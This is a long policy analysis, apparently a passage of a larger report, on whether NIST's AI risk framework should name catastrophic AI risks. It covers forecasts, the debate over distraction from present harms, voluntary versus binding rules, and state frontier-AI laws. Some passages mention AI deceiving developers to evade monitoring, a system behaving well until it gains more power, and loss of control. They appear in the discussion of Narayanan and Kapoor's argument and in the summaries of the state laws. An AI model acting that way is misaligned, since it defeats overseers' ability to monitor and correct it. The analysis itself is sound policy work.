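The experts' estimates were about six times as high for the first event and eight times as high for the second. The organisers encouraged participants to persuade one another, but the participants' views hardly converged over several months. They disagreed more about AI than about any other threat. The figures are out of date, because the tournament ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

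In the same tournament, both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics. Superforecasters expected AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, around 2035, and AI experts around 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025.

The superforecasters' Olympiad forecasts were too low, which is a reason to trust their estimates of catastrophe less, since faster progress leaves less time to prepare. It doesn't show that those estimates are also too low, because a forecaster who misjudges how fast AI improves may still be right about how dangerous it is.

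Forecasters have also made the opposite mistake. Before Hong and colleagues published their results, experts and superforecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. They also overestimated the internet group's success rate, predicting 12%. The experiment soon exposed both errors, but nobody will be able to score a forecast for 2100 until it is too late for the score to help.

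The tournament's estimates also cover all AI systems over most of a century. Even if a developer knew the 12% figure was exactly right, it would not know how much its next model added to the risk.

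## Would explicit coverage crowd out present harms or burden the wrong organisations?

An organisation that spends time on a catastrophe that may never happen has less time for other work. Campaigners against discrimination and surveillance fear that talk of catastrophe takes attention and money from people whom AI already harms. Companies worry instead that firms with harmless systems will have to do pointless paperwork.

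### The charge of distraction

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made the campaigners' case in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Scientific American, 2023). They listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, and wrote that these, "and not the imagined potential to wipe out humanity, are the real threat". *Nature*'s editors agreed in an editorial that year: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. Bender repeated the charge to the BBC in May 2026. She thinks AI companies' warnings draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

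*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out what must be true for talk of extinction to crowd out work on present harms. The talk would have to produce some effect, such as more investment in AI or more influence for technology executives, and that effect would have to take something away from work on present harms. The paper treats the link with investment as doubtful, because the release of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. It gives more weight to the point about executives, since those who oppose regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well delay action on present harms.

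### Experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States.

Some participants read five news headlines with short opening texts about existential threats from AI. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was, and how large its impact would be.

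The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings of *immediate* harms. If the headlines distracted people, the numbers should be negative.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18, statistically significant | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
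| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42, just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |

These verdicts take into account that Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, a few of which would probably look significant by chance. Only the drop in perceived impact supports the critics, and it did not recur in the larger third study. The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants in the third study still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

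Participants read five headlines once, which is a poor proxy for years of news coverage. They could also rate both kinds of harm as very worrying, whereas an agency has to divide its staff between them. Hoes said in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems, which leaves open the possibility that it sometimes does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

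### Budgets, remits and the text of standards

The evidence on institutions consists of a few cases, and in each of them something other than talk of catastrophe could explain the outcome.

Funders continued to support work on AI's present harms after extinction became a prominent topic in spring 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, after giving it $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These funders might have given more or less if extinction had not become a prominent topic.

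Britain offers some support for the critics. When the government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the prime minister said it would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all", according to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The minister responsible, Kyle (2025), told a parliamentary committee that it "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which his department would handle through other programmes. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected. The government's statement to UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), described security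 risks as "the priorities they have always focussed on", which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 remit.

But the institute kept fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms, in its remit and gained a team to study criminal misuse. The government divided the work by whether a risk concerned security, not by whether the harm had already happened.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is the closest parallel to a change in the AI RMF, because its drafting led to a dispute over which risks the text should name. The code advises developers on how to comply with the AI Act. Its second draft put nuclear risks and loss of human oversight in a main list, and fundamental rights in a separate list of "additional" risks to consider. The third draft, in March 2025, made the additional risks "optional", as Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*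 describes. CDT, a digital-rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that discrimination and privacy were on the optional list, although the Act gives them as examples. A joint letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), made the same complaint about child sexual abuse images.

CDT blamed a narrow reading of the Act, under which a risk had to result from a model's most advanced capabilities. WITNESS (2025), a human-rights organisation, thought the drafters wanted to reduce the burden on developers. If WITNESS is right, the two objections to naming catastrophic risk conflict, because drafters who respond to complaints about burden by shortening the list may cut present harms first.

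NIST could avoid the code's problem by adding catastrophic risks without making any other risk optional. But present harms can also be dropped for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk coverage. For example, the White House instructed NIST to remove diversity and misinformation from the AI RMF. A NIST (2026) presentation lists that removal among the agency's tasks, alongside national security evaluations, so the administration's priorities explain both.

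Competition for staff time is a more direct concern. Barrett and colleagues noted that NIST has limited resources for developing guidance, and they drafted their own, assuming that NIST might be unable to. Outside drafts reduce NIST's work, but its staff would still have to review the text and consult the public.

Legislators, at least, can work on both present harms and catastrophic risks. On the same day in October 2026, a House Democrat released a draft bill to help people sue AI developers for harm and a senior Senate Democrat presented a plan for "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

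### The case for resilience instead

Besides objecting to the effect on public attention, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies and that policies designed to stop a catastrophe could make society less safe.

They expect most harm to come from people and organisations that use AI for their own ends. If so, entrenched discrimination, inequality, mass surveillance and concentrated power matter far more than a machine that escapes control. They call catastrophic loss of control a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before more measurements resolved the uncertainty.

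They doubt loss of control because of how organisations adopt technology. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned long before anyone trusted a similar system with a power grid.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy argument is that protecting against one kind of future can weaken protection against another. A government that fears uncontrollable AI will want few organisations to have it, and may use licences, export controls or bans on downloadable models. They call this nonproliferation, and think it would fail because the knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling. They say it would also make more products depend on fewer models, and leave society unprepared if a powerful model leaked.

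They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit and absorb harm wherever it comes from. A model cannot tell whether a persuasive email is for marketing or fraud, so they would rely on email filters and staff training. They would guard against biological weapons by controlling access to dangerous materials and equipment, which also hinders attackers who don't use AI. Other measures include early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They consider these measures worthwhile whatever happens with AI, but admit that one of their proposals, the open release of models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

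The Knight First Amendment Institute's May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* accepts that misuse is a real danger and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. It also calls governments' record on resilience underwhelming. The alternative it proposes therefore depends on investment that governments have so far mostly failed to make.

Critics dispute the assumptions behind this argument. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first aligning it. *AI is not normal technology* calls biological weapons the most concrete catastrophic risk, and argues that some of the 2025 essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. The paperclip example also assumes that a system's behaviour in minor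 jobs predicts its behaviour in important ones, but a system that behaved well only until it had more power would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have seen some deception in leading models, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can manage.

Most of their argument is compatible with naming catastrophic risks in the AI RMF. The 2026 essay defines an extraordinary intervention as one that restricts activity before harm has occurred, limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal government procedure. NIST's guidance would not meet this definition, because it is voluntary and written after public comment. It could also recommend resilience measures, such as fallbacks that work without AI. Even their definition of a speculative risk is a reason to investigate, since astronomers ruled out an impact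 by continuing to observe the asteroid.

The argument is stronger against particular wording. Narayanan and Kapoor would have good grounds to object if NIST advised developers to keep powerful models from the public, or implied that AI safeguards were the main defence against bioterrorism. They warn that relabelling old dangers as AI risks could divert effort from measures that work against every attacker.

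### Shared causes and safeguards

Barrett and colleagues respond to the charge that catastrophic risks distract from present harms by arguing that the two are connected. Harms to individuals can become catastrophic if they accumulate or if many people suffer them at once. Catastrophes also tend to hurt disadvantaged people most, so preventing them is partly a matter of fairness. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adds that, even without superhuman AI, present-day systems could worsen existential threats from other sources.

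Some safeguards address both present harms and catastrophic risks. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer list the ways people might misuse its system and provide a web form, hotline or other channel for reporting misuse. The same list could include deepfake pornography and help with weapons, and the same staff could read the reports. Their guidance also has a section on human rights, which shows that one document can cover both.

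Sharing safeguards lowers the cost of addressing both catastrophic risks and present harms, but an organisation still has to pay for the work that only one of them needs. For example, a laboratory study of whether a model helps novices grow viruses doesn't show whether a hospital's tool ranks black patients too low, and correcting that tool doesn't help prevent a pandemic.

### The cost to organisations with low-risk systems

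Most organisations that use AI have systems no more dangerous than the hospital's. ITI told NIST in 2022 that covering every system would probably be burdensome because AI was so widespread, and asked that organisations be allowed to choose which of their systems the AI RMF would cover. Another commenter on the same draft argued that one approach would not suit every industry, and that measuring reliability or robustness might not be worth the cost for a system that could do no substantial harm.

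Both comments apply to catastrophic risk, although neither was about it. The second commenter also complained of an alarmist tone, but in a passage about bias, so some companies evidently want milder language about present harms too.

A few screening questions could remove most of the work. Suppose 10,000 organisations use the framework, a full assessment of catastrophic risk takes 200 hours, and only 20 organisations need one. Full assessments for everyone would take 2 million hours. If every organisation spent one hour on screening questions and only those 20 continued, the total would be 14,000 hours, less than 1% as much.

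That saving depends on asking the right questions. ITI (2022) had proposed in April that NIST distinguish systems that face people, such as hiring tools, from those that do not, such as tools that analyse weather data or find defects in a factory. It called identical requirements for both "onerous". The distinction makes sense for privacy, but it would be a poor screen for catastrophic risk. It would flag a film recommendation system, which is nearly harmless, but could miss software that balances a national power grid, which may handle no personal data.

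Sorting by industry has a similar weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that risk can vary more between tasks within a field than between fields. For example, an insurer might use AI both to read scanned forms and to refuse claims.

Even well-chosen questions would leave some problems:

- **Missing knowledge.** A deployer may not know what the model inside its product can do, so its honest answer may be wrong.
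- **Changing uses.** Barrett and colleagues warn that customers may put a system to a more sensitive use than its developer intended. An answer given at the design stage can become out of date.
- **Self-interest.** A developer that answers "no" saves itself 200 hours of work, or much more if a "yes" could delay a product.
- **Correlated failure.** Questions about an organisation's own system would miss a weakness in a model that many organisations share.

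The burden can also fall on the wrong developer. ITI observed that the developer of a general-purpose model has little control over how deployers use it. This is a good reason not to ask the developer how a hospital should supervise its nurses, but a much weaker reason not to ask whether the model can help someone make a weapon, because the developer can test for that before any deployer is involved.

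### Innovation and competition

ITI also argued that uniform requirements would end up "disproportionately hindering innovation with no corresponding benefit", but gave no figures. The Trump administration argued similarly in its AI Action Plan that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy" (quoted in IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*). This objection is to regulation, so it applies fully to the voluntary AI RMF only if courts, insurers or customers come to expect compliance.

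Clear rules can also speed up innovation. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose many restrictions on AI, give the example of small drones in the United States. After the aviation regulator set clear requirements in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly. NIST's existing advice on when to stop work does not define "catastrophic", so it may deter a cautious small company more than a precise threshold that plainly excluded it.

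Explicit coverage could harm competition because a fixed cost weighs more heavily on a small company. If a study of whether a model helps people make weapons cost $2 million, it would take 0.01% of the annual revenue of a developer that earned $20 billion, but 10% of the revenue of one that earned $20 million. *EU AI Act*, a comment on the EU code by Hugging Face, which hosts freely available models, complained that some requirements for open-source models without systemic risk were redundant and could add administrative work. It did not measure the effect on competition.

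Limiting expensive tests to the most capable models would reduce this problem, since the companies that build them are usually large. It would not help a small company that developed a highly capable model cheaply, but exempting that company because of its size would make little sense if its model were just as dangerous. The government could pay for the tests instead. If the cost drove small developers out of the market, the danger of correlated failure would grow.

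## Can a voluntary framework for single organisations reduce a risk to everyone?

The companies that build the most capable AI models are free to ignore the AI RMF. Those that use it decide for themselves how much risk to accept, and none of them has to find out how much risk the others are taking. Some people therefore think a voluntary framework is the wrong way to prevent a global catastrophe, however well NIST words it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal for binding rules, criticises companies for "deciding for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough".

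### How separate decisions add up

Suppose ten companies develop the most capable models, and each accepts some chance every year of causing a global catastrophe. The table shows the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe if the companies' risks are independent.

| Chance each developer accepts per year | Combined chance per year | Combined chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| All ten accept 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% |
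| All ten accept 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100 | 26% |
| Nine accept 1 in 100,000 and one accepts 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100 | 26% |

A manager might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance that their company causes a catastrophe in a given year. If all ten companies accepted that risk every year, the chance of a catastrophe within 30 years would be about one in four.

How much voluntary guidance could help depends on where the risk comes from. If all ten companies started with a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year and guidance persuaded nine of them to cut theirs to 1 in 100,000, the combined risk would fall from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 900. If one reckless company caused nearly all the risk, as in the last row, extra care by the other nine would barely reduce it, and the reckless company is the least likely to follow voluntary advice.

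### Making developers prove that a model is safe

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter system for the most advanced models. A regulator would set a maximum acceptable probability for each type of catastrophe, and a developer would have to show that a model's risks were below these limits before building or releasing it. Their illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, and 1 in 10,000 for a large increase in discrimination. They take the idea from fields such as nuclear power, where a reactor's designer must show that serious damage to the core would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

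They contrast this with NIST's AI RMF, which companies can ignore and which sets no acceptable level of risk. They "agree strongly" with its sentence on stopping work when catastrophic risks are present, but would prefer a regulator to review the evidence and decide when work should stop.

The two approaches differ most for a developer that has never tested its model. It can continue under the AI RMF but could not under affirmative safety, because it would have no evidence of safety to show the regulator.

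The proposal's weakness is that nobody knows how to prove such a small probability. Even for a failure that testers can safely repeat, they would need about 300,000 independent trials without a single failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, and nobody can run trials of a pandemic. Wasil and colleagues would therefore accept other evidence, such as studies of a model's internal workings, mathematical proofs about its behaviour, and checks on the company's security and safety culture. They acknowledged in 2024 that research on models' internal workings could not yet meaningfully strengthen a safety case. A regulator might have to forbid every advanced model if it applied the limits literally, but accepting expert judgement instead would leave it less certain than people might infer from the numbers.

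A limit on each developer's risk also does not cap the total. If 100 developers each just met a yearly limit of 1 in 100,000, their combined risk would be about 1 in 1,000 a year. The regulator would have to tighten the limit as more developers entered the market.

Affirmative safety and the AI RMF are compatible. Evan Murphy, who co-wrote the paper, also helped write UC Berkeley guidance that applies the AI RMF to general-purpose models. The disagreement is about whether voluntary guidance is enough.

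Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, questioned 24 US specialists over three rounds in early 2025. Of 11 types of measure, the specialists considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising, and mandatory standards and mandatory audits among the least. But they were not very optimistic about any of the measures, and they were judging political feasibility as well as desirability. Their answers are a reason to improve voluntary guidance while binding rules are unlikely, though they are weak evidence that such guidance would prevent a catastrophe.

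### When a law rewards companies for following NIST

A legislature can give force to voluntary guidance by offering legal protection to companies that follow it. Colorado tried this in 2024 with a law against discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people. Companies using such systems had to take reasonable care, and could show this by maintaining a risk-management programme consistent with the AI RMF, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains.

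No company ever used this protection, because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the 2024 law took effect, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). The new law starts on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of care, the risk-management programme and the legal defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Companies will instead have 60 days to correct a violation after the state's attorney general notifies them.

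Texas still offers some protection under the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which came into force in January 2026. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review told businesses that compliance with frameworks such as the AI RMF "offers legal protection", but the Act's wording is narrower. It protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

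This gives a developer little reason to work on catastrophic risk. The Texas law mainly forbids intentional misconduct, such as designing a system to encourage suicide or crime. A developer is not liable if someone else uses its system in a forbidden way, so a company whose model helped a stranger make a pathogen would probably not need the defence. It could also choose a recognised framework that does not mention catastrophes. The maximum penalty for a single violation is $200,000, with up to $40,000 a day if it continues.

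However, the Texas defence refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile. If NIST added a procedure for catastrophic risks, a company relying on the profile for its defence would have to take that procedure into account, without any new vote in Texas. If NIST deleted the entry on biological and other weapons, that entry would also drop out of the Texas defence.

### Customers, insurers and courts

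A government department could refuse to buy a model unless its developer had followed the AI RMF, and an insurer could make the same demand before selling a policy. In a negligence case, victims could cite NIST's advice as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. The advice would help them more if NIST defined "catastrophic", because a company cannot easily be at fault for misjudging a condition that NIST has not defined.

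*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* argues that courts are less certain about liability because AI has no agreed hazard levels or safeguards. It also points out that military procurement requires a new weapon to pass safety reviews and independent testing before soldiers use it, while commercial AI has no equivalent rules.

A government purchasing rule has an advantage over a lawsuit because the government can refuse an unsafe model before it harms anyone. A company cannot pay for the damage from a global catastrophe afterwards. But a developer that earned most of its money from private customers could give up government contracts and carry on as before.

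### What companies have done without a law

The leading developers have written safety policies, and some of their commitments have been more specific than anything in NIST's AI RMF. In 2023, Anthropic promised not to develop models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse until its security was strong enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal them. But a company can change its policy at any time. TIC's en la Web's *Ningún laboratorio de IA pasa de un C+* (2026), a Spanish article on AI safety grades, reports that developers have been withdrawing commitments they once used to win trust.

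It is hard to tell how much the AI RMF has changed what organisations do. Counting the companies that say they use it would not show this, because NIST lets an organisation choose only some of the subcategories. Two companies could both claim to use the AI RMF and have no practice in common. Some companies would also have adopted the same practices without it.

Grades for companies' safety work are more informative, although they do not isolate the effect of NIST's advice. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published seven independent experts' grades for nine companies. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta received a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Krishan (2026) notes in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that the industry did especially badly on existential safety.

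The Institute has campaigned for attention to existential risk since before the AI RMF existed, and another organisation might have chosen different criteria. Still, the wide range of grades supports the objection to voluntary guidance, since all these companies had free access to NIST's advice. DeepSeek is Chinese and Mistral is French, so even a binding US framework might not apply to all of their work.

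### What one company's risk report left out

Anthropic has the highest grade, but it still gives the public an incomplete picture of the risk that AI could speed up AI research so much that people have too little time to understand and control the next models.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR used the company's figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

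The public statement was consistent with that estimate but left out how close the estimate was to two, so a reader could easily have thought that Anthropic was well below that level. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that describing the factor as roughly two would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

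Anthropic had set the threshold, measured its own progress towards it and written the public account. It also controlled much of what METR could publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. This may be a good reason to keep the details secret, but without them the public cannot check the conclusion. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had earlier reviewed another part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of that review, but made no redactions.

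The episode is also evidence that voluntary disclosure can work. Anthropic did not have to show METR the private version, and METR could not have found the discrepancy without it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Zvi was grateful that the company had revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information. But a developer that published nothing and gave outside evaluators no access would have avoided the criticism, which gives companies a reason to disclose less.

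METR is also trying to estimate the total. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a plan to combine assessments of individual companies into a public assessment of the whole industry, focused on loss of control. The first such report, in 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the three companies that received an F took part, so the total still omits some of the developers that most need examining.

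### Box-ticking and internal audit

A company can follow a framework on paper without changing any of its decisions. Schuett and Anderljung warned NIST in 2022 that some organisations might engage only superficially with unlikely but severe risks and implement the AI RMF "in a box-ticking fashion". They noted that NIST advised organisations to check periodically whether the framework had improved their risk management, without specifying how.

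Schuett and Anderljung proposed that organisations use internal audit, which many large companies already have. Project staff manage risks day to day, supervised by a risk or compliance team. Internal auditors are independent of both groups and check whether the arrangement works. Schuett and Anderljung wanted NIST to recommend auditors for AI in particular and to explain how the auditors' job differs from the compliance team's.

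Suppose a developer keeps a list of ways people might misuse its model. A compliance officer could confirm that the list exists and is up to date. An auditor could also ask whether the company had ever delayed a release or added a safeguard because of something on the list. If it had done neither in several years, the list might be a formality. Before a public risk report is published, an auditor could also compare it with the private version and object if the public one sounded more certain.

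NIST did not add an internal audit function to the final Core. The nearest equivalent is Measure 1.3, which calls for regular assessments to involve internal experts who did not build the system, or independent assessors.

Internal auditors still work for the company. They can find out whether managers respected the company's risk tolerance, but they have no authority to change that tolerance on behalf of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe. They also cannot inspect competitors. Internal audit is therefore a good way to counter box-ticking, but it does little to reduce the combined risk from all developers.

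### A national assessment of the total

The federal government is better placed than a single organisation to consider the combined risk, and Congress has already assigned it part of that work. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires a national assessment that includes even very unlikely threats. The resulting report must also explain what limits the government's ability to assess these risks, and how more research, money or legal powers could help.

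The first report was due in December 2023. RAND, a US research institute, carried out an assessment for the Department of Homeland Security and published it the following year as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). It covers AI alongside asteroids, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

The researchers estimated that a supervolcano erupts about once every 15,000 years, but gave no comparable figure for AI. They called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" because it depends on what people decide about safety and use, and they found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling. They could not say with confidence whether the risk would rise over the next decade, but they concluded that AI makes other catastrophic risks worse, including nuclear war and pandemics, and could destabilise governments, economies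 and critical infrastructure.

RAND's suggestions for reducing the risk include human oversight of important decisions, monitoring after release, and the ability to withdraw a system that causes harm. These overlap with advice in the AI RMF. RAND also lists a pause in AI development until safety protocols exist, which no single company could bring about.

RAND wrote that no approach to response and recovery was applicable to an AI catastrophe, because the possible routes and outcomes were too uncertain. This seems too pessimistic. A hospital that can treat patients without AI is better prepared for an AI failure, whether the cause is an attack, a software fault or a loss of control.

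In the Act, Congress required the government to add an annex to its emergency plans, with a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe. The strategy must cover a long failure of several levels of critical infrastructure, which a severe correlated failure could cause.

The department does not appear to have published such an annex. The Federal Emergency Management Agency shares these duties, but its future has been uncertain. Within days of returning to office in January 2025, President Trump called for the agency to be dissolved in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026).

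The next report is not due until 2033, a long wait when AI changes every few months. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland have since asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. These judgements have the same weaknesses as other forecasts of catastrophe, but the survey shows that a government could update its information more than once a decade.

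The Act places no duties on AI companies, so the government would still need their help to make a better estimate. The AI RMF could contribute if developers recorded catastrophic risks in a common format and agreed to share the results.

### How easily governments can reverse course

NIST can revise the AI RMF without a vote in Congress, and an administration can order changes, as one did in 2025. Schuett and Anderljung wanted frequent updates, perhaps every two years, because the risks change quickly. NIST can add advice on a new danger in a few months, but a later administration can use the same process to have it removed.

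A law is harder to change than a voluntary framework, but it does not always last longer. Colorado replaced its 2024 law before that law took effect, while the sentence on stopping work in NIST's voluntary framework has remained in place since January 2023. The federal government has also opposed state AI laws. President Trump issued an order in December 2025 to limit them, and his administration joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's original law, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. When the governor of Texas signed his state's law in 2025, he noted in a message from his office that Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws.

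NIST's text could outlast a change of policy if other organisations copied it. If a customer wrote a particular version of the advice on catastrophic risks into a five-year contract, it could enforce that version for all five years, even if NIST deleted the advice in the first year.

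## How have other governments and legislatures defined catastrophic AI risk?

NIST advises organisations to stop work when catastrophic risks are present, but it has never defined "catastrophic". Three US states have written a definition into law, with a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The European Union's AI Act uses a different term and sets no casualty threshold. China discusses catastrophic dangers in general guidance, and the United Kingdom relies mostly on research and voluntary pledges. In early December 2026, members of the US Congress were discussing three further proposals.

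### One definition in three states

California enacted SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models, on 29 September 2025. Under the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to harm that meets three conditions:

- The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
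- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or evades the control of its developer or user; or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

If a developer could foresee that an attacker might use its model's expert advice to release a toxic gas in a railway station and seriously injure 60 people, the risk would be catastrophic under the law even if nobody was likely to die.

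The legislature's definition excludes risks from information that people can find in "substantially similar form" outside an AI model, such as instructions on a public website. This test resembles an uplift study, but it compares the information itself rather than what people manage to do with it. A model that explains to a novice why an experiment failed may draw only on public facts, but it is unclear whether such tailored help exists elsewhere in a similar form.

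The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it probably does not cover an accident with a military AI system that the government uses lawfully, no matter how many people it could kill. The definition sets no minimum probability. A risk has to be "material", but the law does not define that word, so developers have some room to disregard very unlikely risks.

Legislators in California and New York considered a higher threshold. An earlier draft of SB 53 set it at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis. New York's RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes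 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same term, threshold and list of causes as California's law. Summaries written before March 2026 therefore give an outdated threshold for New York.

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its definition of catastrophic risk is virtually identical to those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

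### What the state laws require

All three laws apply to developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A hospital that uses an AI tool to rank patients has no duties under these laws. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies might pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and that it might then need to pass another law.

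In California, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides which capabilities are dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The company must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment with each new frontier model. It can still withdraw a safety commitment, but it must publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days.

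Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Most of these incidents involve actual harm. But developers must also report if a model deceives them to evade monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state could then learn of the risk before the model has hurt anyone.

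None of these duties limits how much risk a company may accept. A developer could decide that a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe was tolerable, explain its reasoning in its framework, and release the model. If a large developer breaks its own framework, New York's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of that revenue.

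AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Transparency holds companies to their promises but has less effect on a company that promises little.

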